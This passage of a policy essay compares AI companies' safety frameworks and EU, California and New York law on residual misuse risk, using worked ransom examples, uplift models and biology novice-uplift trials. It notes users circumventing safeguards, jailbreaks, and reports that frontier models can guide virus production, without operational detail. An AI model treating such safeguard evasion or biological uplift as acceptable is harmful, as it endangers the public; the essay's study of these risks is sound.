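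Anthropic can also change these promises, though its board must approve any amendment after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that, in replacing the old policy, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve safeguards is stronger than OpenAI's expectation of improvement, but much weaker than a legal duty, which the company could not rewrite.

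### How twelve company frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with the passages and reasoning behind it.

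Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Copying would help less in risk analysis and evaluation, where it would raise the median company's score from 17% to only 28%.

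Risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is prepared to accept, is part of that weak area. The researchers wanted companies to define it by the probability and severity of harm, and every company scored below 25%. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria for when those words applied. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to examine. An implicit tolerance also makes it hard to notice if the company later relaxes its standards.

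The missing tolerances also matter for a continuing duty to reduce risk, because if a company states only that its residual risk is acceptable, nobody else can tell whether that risk is just under the upper threshold or already close to trivial.

However, a company could earn a perfect score without committing to keep reducing risk that was already below its tolerance. In the study's ideal framework, a company pairs each warning sign with a required level of protection. For example, if a model passed a certain score on a biology test, its classifiers might have to block a certain share of attacks. The company would have to show that the pairing kept residual risk below its tolerance, with a safety margin. This single, well-defined limit would be a large improvement on what most companies had, but it would not by itself require a company already below it to adopt another cheap safeguard.

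The scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than their documents suggest, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores also reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They predate the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% is not a score for the current version.

### The EU's safety margin

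The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

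Under the Code, each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. These criteria usually define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it finds every individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable steps before continuing.

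The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for capability gains after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users circumvent. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

In the ransom example, the developer's limit is $35 million of expected harm a year, and its estimate is $30 million. If the developer adds a 25% margin because the true figure might be higher, the estimate rises to $37.5 million and the model fails the test. With the identity check, the estimate falls to $25 million, or $31.25 million with the margin, so the model passes.

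In this case the margin has the same effect as a continuing duty, but the developer needs the check only because it is unsure whether the risk is below the limit. If new studies showed that the estimate was accurate to within 10%, the cautious figure without the check would be $33 million, and the developer could release the model without the check. Under a continuing duty, the developer would still need a good reason to leave it out.

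The Code requires companies to keep monitoring their models after release and to update their reports to the EU's AI Office, at least every six months for their most capable models. If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, for example because users have found better jailbreaks, the company must bring it back to an acceptable level. This duty to keep risk within the limit is easier to satisfy than a duty to keep reducing risk that is already below it.

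### Article 9 and the meaning of "technically feasible"

Article 9 of the AI Act has the strongest wording on residual risk. It covers high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to choose staff, banks use to assess borrowers and governments use at borders. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might have to consider whether an employer could use it to screen out women. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so Article 9 does not directly govern the biological and cyber risks in the companies' frameworks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

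The article requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". When choosing safeguards, the provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add suitable controls.

If the second requirement still applies once the risk is acceptable, it is stricter than ALARP. A provider would have to do everything technically feasible, so it could not reject a safeguard even if the cost were disproportionate to the benefit.

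In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's draft of the Act, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this requirement would be unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would not serve proportionate regulation or public trust. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced a standard of reasonableness and left room to consider costs and benefits. They used negligence law and medical device regulation to explain what a reasonable judgement would involve, and wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks were acceptable.

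The final Act did not settle the matter. Parliament wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the Act omits "reasonably" from that phrase. Someone who favours the strict reading can argue that legislators considered a reasonableness limit and left it out. They can also point to the EU's medical device rules, which do not take cost into account.

But Article 9 does use the word "reasonably" elsewhere, where it limits the risks it covers to those that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. On the strict reading, this limit only identifies the risks that a provider can control. On the more lenient reading, it excuses the provider from unreasonable measures, which might include very expensive ones. The article also calls for an appropriate balance in carrying out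 the Act's requirements.

The lenient reading is easier to apply. It is almost always technically feasible to make an AI system safer by having it do less. A hiring tool, for example, could avoid ranking applicants unfairly by not ranking them at all. The law needs some limit on the safeguards it requires if providers are to sell useful systems, but that limit need not be an ordinary cost-benefit test. A court could exclude safeguards that destroy a system's usefulness while still requiring expensive ones, as the medical device rules do. Article 9 clearly requires more than an acceptable level of risk on paper, but how much more will be uncertain until a court decides.

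### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before deployment. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how much risk may remain.

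Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague, because precise ones are easier to break. For example, a developer that promised to adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard would be at greater risk of a fine than one that promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

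OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet baseline legal requirements and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go beyond them. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Penalties for violating a compliance document would not necessarily apply to promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. For example, Anthropic might not violate SB 53 by ignoring its upleveling clause.

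New York came closer to legislating a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could have asked whether a developer had left out an obvious and inexpensive safeguard, much as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban on deploying such models and made the Act similar to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

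There is no equivalent federal statute. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would prevent developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill does not set a level of residual risk at which misuse safeguards would be enough.

### The terms compared

| Policy or law | When misuse safeguards suffice | What follows |
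|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals and small teams are not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Some further reduction: protections may not weaken, and the company tries to match better ones at similar cost; also weighs benefits |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Stops at the threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Residual risk is "within acceptable levels", with a margin | Stops at the threshold |
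| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case shows that the risk is acceptable | Stops at the threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Risk is moderate or lower | Stops at the threshold; weighs benefits |
| xAI, August 2025 | The system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Stops at the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a margin | Stops at the threshold, but the company must keep checking |
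| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Further reduction "as far as technically feasible"; the role of cost is disputed |
| California, SB 53 | The company decides in its own framework | No rule |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | The company decides in its own framework | No rule |

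## Why reduce misuse risk that is already below the threshold?

Misuse below the threshold still harms people, and protecting some of them may cost very little. In the ransom example, the developer has met its limit of $35 million a year, but a $200,000 identity check would save small firms another $5 million. If the developer's obligations end at the limit, it can ignore the check. Companies may also set thresholds in the wrong place or understate their risk to land just below them, and total harm can keep growing while every company stays within its limit. The arguments against going further are that a fixed limit is clearer and easier to enforce, and that criminals turned away by one company may use another's model.

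### Why a limit is a poor place to stop

A limit on intolerable harm determines whether a developer may release a model, but how safe the model should be also depends on the cost of making it safer. Koessler and colleagues point out that with a single threshold, the only way to allow for high safety costs is to make the threshold less strict. The looser threshold then applies to every developer, including those that could reduce their risk cheaply. With two thresholds, a regulator can set the upper one without regard to cost. Between the two, developers must make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which takes cost into account.

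In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that how developers build AI matters as well as whether they build it, because they can change the size of its risks. A pass-or-fail limit mainly addresses whether they build it.

Even people who work with thresholds expect developers to do more than meet them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that argues its safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold. If tests predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to correct the problem. In a footnote, they say they expect real developers to respond as quickly as feasible where reducing the risk is tractable or would make a large difference, "even if it is already below the threshold". Their safety case does not require this and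 does not depend on it.

### Misplaced thresholds and convenient estimates

Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may inadvertently accept more risk from one capability than from another. Suppose a company's biology threshold corresponds to $2 million of expected harm a year and its cyber threshold to $30 million. A model just above the first and just below the second would get expensive biological safeguards and no new cyber ones, although most of the harm would come from cyberattacks. Under a continuing duty to reduce risk even below the threshold, the company would also have to consider cheap cyber safeguards.

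The company would need risk estimates to do this, and those are unreliable. But a decision about one safeguard can often be right even when the estimate is far off. If the estimate that the identity check prevents $5 million of harm is ten times too high, the check still prevents $500,000 of harm and costs $200,000. A much smaller error can change whether a model is below the threshold. If a model's total harm is estimated at $30 million and the true figure is 20% higher, the model exceeds a $35 million limit.

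Thresholds also give companies a reason to estimate that risk is low. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main arguments against risk thresholds, since a company can use the uncertainty in its estimates to get the result it wants. GovAI describes the same problem with capability thresholds. Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

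Even a company acting in good faith can find it difficult to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The AI research threshold concerns misaligned AI, not misuse, but Anthropic handled a misuse threshold similarly in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before determining whether the model needed them.

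A continuing duty to reduce risk would weaken, but not remove, a company's incentive to understate its estimate of harm. Suppose a model's estimated harm is $36 million, and getting it under the $35 million limit would cost $10 million. With only a threshold, a company that lowers the estimate to $34 million saves $10 million. With a continuing duty as well, it would still have to consider much the same safeguards, each with an estimated benefit about 6% lower. It could then try to understate those benefits or exaggerate the costs, and a regulator would have to check many small estimates instead of one large one.

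### Many models and cheaper safeguards

If eight developers each leave $30 million of expected harm, all are under the $35 million limit, but the total could reach $240 million. That would happen only if each model led to separate attacks. If the same thousand gangs choose among eight similar models, the total stays near $30 million. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a new model may attract some new criminals and give existing ones more options.

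Regulators can deal with this by limiting the total risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator could set a similar limit for the whole industry, but it would have to divide the limit among competing companies and cut every share when a new company arrived. A continuing duty to reduce risk wouldn't cap the total, but it would require each company to reduce its contribution wherever it easily could, without anyone having to agree on shares.

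The difficulty of building safeguards also changes quickly. When Anthropic set its February 2026 goal for finding jailbreaks, it called this a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it met the goal by October. An inspector could reasonably have accepted in February that testing of this quality was impracticable, but Anthropic could hardly argue that in October. The duty would therefore have required the company to reconsider, whereas a threshold set in February would have been no harder to meet in October.

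Companies sometimes make such improvements voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety guardrails, although no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, and most may have had little to do with misuse, but it suggests that a leading developer can have a lot of useful safety work left even when nothing forces it to act. Voluntary efforts can end when money is short or a rival catches up, which is a reason not to rely on them, even though Anthropic's example could also support leaving the matter to companies.

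### The case for thresholds alone

A developer that only has to meet a threshold knows when it has finished. It can plan a release, budget for the safeguards and show a regulator that it has complied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members' frameworks concentrate on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks and have clear thresholds at which a company may pause.

Setting the limit in advance also guards against motivated reasoning. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies have strong incentives to argue, once they have the results, that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A threshold ties the estimate to a decision, so a company cannot simply record a worrying result and carry on. If the threshold applies to harm, it can also keep safety spending consistent across different dangers, while leaving companies free to find the cheapest way of meeting it. Under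 a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable", a company can argue afterwards that a safeguard it left out would have cost too much, while its critics can argue after an attack that the safeguard was obviously worthwhile. British courts are supposed to judge by what the company could have known beforehand, but it is hard to set aside the knowledge that an attack happened.

A company also has a limited number of people who understand misuse, and an engineer working to cut ransom losses from $30 million to $25 million can't work on pathogens at the same time. In principle, the duty allows for this because it weighs the staff time a safeguard needs against its benefit. But recording why the company rejected each possible safeguard also takes time, and critics fear that regulators would keep demanding more. Most of the evidence for that fear comes from nuclear power.

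These are good reasons to keep an upper threshold, and the continuing duty would leave it in place. A developer above the threshold would still have to stop, regardless of cost. But a developer below it would lose certainty about its obligations. In older industries, relevant good practice restores much of that certainty. AI has few such standards, so the objection is strongest now and should weaken as regulators endorse more of them.

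The argument from clarity also assumes that the threshold is clear, as a limit of $35 million or 1 in 20 answered requests would be. "Sufficiently minimize" is vaguer, so a company that stops reducing risk once it meets that standard gives up further reductions without gaining much certainty.

### Would a stricter threshold do the same?

A regulator that thinks too much risk remains could lower the limit. This would work well if every developer faced similar costs, but that is unlikely. For example, a chatbot company's model might leave $30 million of expected harm, and a coding company's model $18 million. The chatbot company could get down to $25 million with the $200,000 identity check, but reaching $20 million would cost another $60 million because the model would have to refuse so much legitimate security work. The coding company could get down to $14 million for $100,000.

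| Rule | Chatbot company | Coding company | Total harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $35 million | Stays at $30 million | Stays at $18 million | $48 million | None |
| Limit of $20 million | Falls to $20 million | Stays at $18 million | $38 million | $60.2 million |
| Limit of $35 million plus the duty | Falls to $25 million | Falls to $14 million | $39 million | $0.3 million |

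The stricter limit forces the chatbot company to spend $60 million to prevent the last $5 million of harm, but lets the coding company skip a $100,000 safeguard that would prevent $4 million of harm. The duty prevents almost as much harm in total for a tiny fraction of the cost. A regulator could match it by giving each company its own limit and revising the limits whenever a safeguard became cheaper, but that would amount to enforcing a continuing duty.

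The duty does better here because of the costs chosen for this example. If neither company had a cheap safeguard, the duty would leave total harm at $48 million, while the stricter limit would still guarantee a reduction. A regulator that cannot accept $30 million of harm from one model should therefore lower the upper threshold. The duty is meant for harm that the regulator will accept only if preventing it would cost too much.

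### What is the risk compared with?

The hardest objection to the duty is that one developer's extra safeguards may not prevent any harm. If a rival's model is just as useful to ransom gangs and they can switch freely, the identity check will make them switch, and their victims will still lose $30 million. The developer will have spent $200,000 and made some honest customers prove their identity for no benefit.

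The strength of this argument depends partly on the baseline used to measure marginal risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

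Both kinds of baseline are in use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk in a world without language models, estimated largely from historical rates and past cases, and then calculates how much the models add. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the ransom example, the safeguarded model adds either $10 million a year or nothing, depending on the baseline.

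Comparing a new system with existing ones is common in other industries. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, which prevents standards from falling. AI companies' comparisons can lower standards by letting a company do less because a competitor does less. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

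### Company clauses about rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Framework | How rivals' models may count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
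| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the attack would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |
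| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the September 2025 version lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment, without specifying a method.

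Meta's test has a logical gap. If either of two models would be enough to carry out an attack, the attack would still occur without one of them, so neither is essential and the test would count neither as critical. Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference because the others took none. Some legal systems would still hold every owner liable.

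### Anthropic's two sets of standards

Anthropic's policy accounts for competition more than any other developer's does. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

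Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Critics see the split as a retreat. According to thezvi, the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He also argues that the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, so a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. That is true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't address Anthropic's point that one company cannot make the industry safe by itself.

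A better answer is that Anthropic's argument is about pausing training. A company may well lose its position if it stops training for a year, but not if it spends $200,000 on an identity check. The duty requires only measures whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to their benefit, and few of those would let a careless rival take the lead. The argument would be harder to answer for an expensive safeguard that drove away many customers.

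Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to justify risk by pointing to other developers. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

### How many misusers would switch?

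Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for total misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Criminals must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may use the best-known model without realising that an obscure one would be more helpful. Moving from a hosted chatbot to a downloadable model may require better hardware and more skill. A criminal can sometimes combine models with different strengths to do something that neither model could do alone.

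A company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and their published test results may not be comparable. Competitive pressure gives the company a reason to underrate safeguards it cannot see. Even for open-weight models, which anyone can examine, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare them with the alternatives.

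If some attackers switch to another model, a safeguard does less good, but it may still be worth its cost. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, offer equally capable models, and 500 of the thousand ransom gangs use each. With either model, 3% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The identity check costs each company $200,000 a year and reduces the success rate on its own model to 2.5%.

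| Who adopts the check | Alder's gangs that switch to Birch | Total harm | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | $30 million | None | None |
| Alder only | None | $27.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Alder only | 80% | $29.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Alder only | All | $30 million | None | $0.2 million |
| Both | None | $25 million | $5 million | $0.4 million |

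Even if 80% of Alder's gangs leave, the check prevents harm worth two and a half times its cost. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test only if more than 92% leave. The duty therefore needs no special exception for switching. The developer estimates how much harm the safeguard would prevent in total, not just on its own model, and compares that with the cost.

The last two rows show why one company's marginal risk is a poor guide for an industry. If every gang would switch, Alder and Birch can each correctly say that their own check would achieve nothing while the other has none. Neither adopts it, although together they could prevent $5 million of harm for $400,000. Now suppose both already have the check and Birch drops it. All the gangs move to Birch, harm rises to $30 million, and Alder's check no longer makes any difference, so Alder drops it too. Restoring Birch's check would then prevent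 nothing, because the gangs would move to Alder.

Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow the race, though a company can keep that promise by being only slightly more protective. A law that applied to both companies would stop the race if regulators judged each safeguard on the assumption that competitors under the same law would adopt it too. The benefit of the check would then be $5 million for the pair, whatever either company expected the other to do.

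### The moving baseline

Standards can also decline without anyone removing a safeguard. Alaga and Chen argue that if each new model is compared with a baseline that includes existing AI models, each may look only slightly riskier than what is already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This is the "boiling frog" dynamic that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

Suppose ransom attacks cost $20 million a year before AI, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than $5 million to the harm possible with the riskiest model available. Each new model adds $4 million, so each one passes. After ten releases, annual harm has tripled to $60 million. If the companies had measured every model against the world before AI and allowed a total increase of $15 million, the fourth release would have failed, because it would have brought the increase to $16 million.

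Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. They do not propose a continuing duty. But a fixed baseline can be unfair once total harm has passed the limit. If rivals have already pushed annual harm to $60 million, a company cannot bring it back to $35 million alone and should not be judged as though it could. A continuing duty asks for something the company can do, which is to adopt the safeguards that still prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

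The blog post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the concept of marginal risk. Its example is a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. If the two risks were independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic would rise from 1% to 1.99%, so each laboratory would still add almost its full 1%. Misuse is different because attackers can choose between models, so one company's risk can partly replace another's. The comparison with rivals is therefore relevant only to the extent that they would attract the same attackers.

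Risks below the threshold are most likely to add up with open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against justifying each open release by comparing it with the previous one, which could let total risk grow exponentially. Because downloaded models remain available, some safeguards on hosted models may stop being worthwhile. If a free model gives ransom gangs exactly the same help as a hosted one and nearly all of them would switch to it, the hosted model's developer could lawfully refuse the identity check under ALARP. The developer would need evidence that the gangs would switch, and would have to reconsider if its next model could do something the free one could not.

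## How can the remaining misuse risk be estimated?

To estimate misuse risk, a developer needs the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each success. The ransom example used invented numbers for all three. For a real model, researchers can measure some of them in experiments but have to ask experts to judge the rest. The resulting risk estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it can still help a developer choose between safeguards.

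### An uplift model

Clymer and colleagues base their hypothetical safety case on a calculation they call an uplift model. It compares the expected harm when people can use the safeguarded model with the expected harm when they cannot. It covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts only attempts that someone works on for more than two weeks.

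Experts first estimate *a*, the number of attempts in a year, and *D*, the average damage from a successful one. They then estimate how long people would persist. Some would give up after three weeks and a few would carry on for a year, so this input is a distribution of times, *f(t)*. The last input is a curve, *p(t)*, which gives the chance of success for someone who has invested time *t*. The curve climbs faster for people who have a capable model to help them. The risk is then

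R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, so the formula multiplies attempts, damage and that average.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. The developer pays testers to seek answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long the safeguards hold them up. It measures the effect of account bans separately and adds that time on. The model then assumes that a novice would make the same requests as before, in the same order, but more slowly. If *r* is the number of requests, *Q* the number a novice would make each day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the total delay, then

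p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Suppose 60 days of work with an unsafeguarded model would give someone a 1% chance of success, and safeguards would add 40 days of delay. With safeguards, that person would need 100 days to reach a 1% chance, and anyone who gave up sooner would not reach it.

Uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R without any model. (The paper's printed formula for risk without a model contains the success curve for an unsafeguarded one. This must be a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for the no-AI case.)

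### A worked example

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year at one kind of attack. Eight attempts are short and two are long, and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average.

| | Chance of success, short attempts | Chance of success, long attempts | Expected deaths a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.1% | 2 | None |
| Unsafeguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 28 | 26 |
| Safeguarded model | 0.05% | 0.4% | 12 | 10 |

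With the safeguarded model, the eight short attempts produce 0.004 expected successes a year and the two long ones produce 0.008, for a total of 0.012 successes, or 12 expected deaths, a year. Two of those deaths would be expected without AI, so the uplift is 10 deaths a year.

If the threshold is an uplift of 20 deaths a year, the developer can't release the unsafeguarded model but can release the safeguarded one. It would still have a continuing duty to reduce the remaining 10 deaths. Two-thirds of the risk now comes from the two people who persist, so the developer might start with them. A new safeguard that cut their chance of success from 0.4% to 0.3% would prevent two expected deaths a year, and the developer could weigh that benefit against the safeguard's cost.

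Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six simplifying assumptions and accept that some are false, but they think a developer can make each one conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, although a helpful model might lead more people to try. If attempts rose from ten to fifteen in the same proportions, expected deaths with the safeguarded model would rise from 12 to 18 and uplift from 10 to 16. Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by saving time. A model that helped someone plan a deadlier attack would also increase *D*.

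### Trials with novices

Researchers have studied the chance of success more closely than the other inputs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance and had to find out which methods and materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is better evidence about an unsafeguarded model than a safeguarded one.

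Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

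That range, from a moderate hindrance to a substantial help, is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is still useful for the uplift model because it suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices much less than the unsafeguarded model does in the worked example, where it makes long attempts ten times as likely to succeed. But the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete one continuous project, as a real attacker would. The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

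It is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find where they had gone wrong. For one task, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials with the right method, partly because the models had given bad advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

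A lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and better advice could remove some of the other obstacles. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial with current models might find more uplift. The transcripts can't show how much more, because some of the people who received bad advice might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

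Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user could probably get more out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests the delay, *E(r)*, was short for at least some requests.

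*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. This is further evidence that the models' advice has improved. Hong and colleagues ran their trial to test a separate question, whether a novice could follow such advice.

Trials like these are too slow to inform each release. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. It cost $1.9 million, which a large developer can afford, but it also took four people more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that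 companies run on every model. Between trials, a company might operate at a higher risk than it realised. The researcher considers this tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards.

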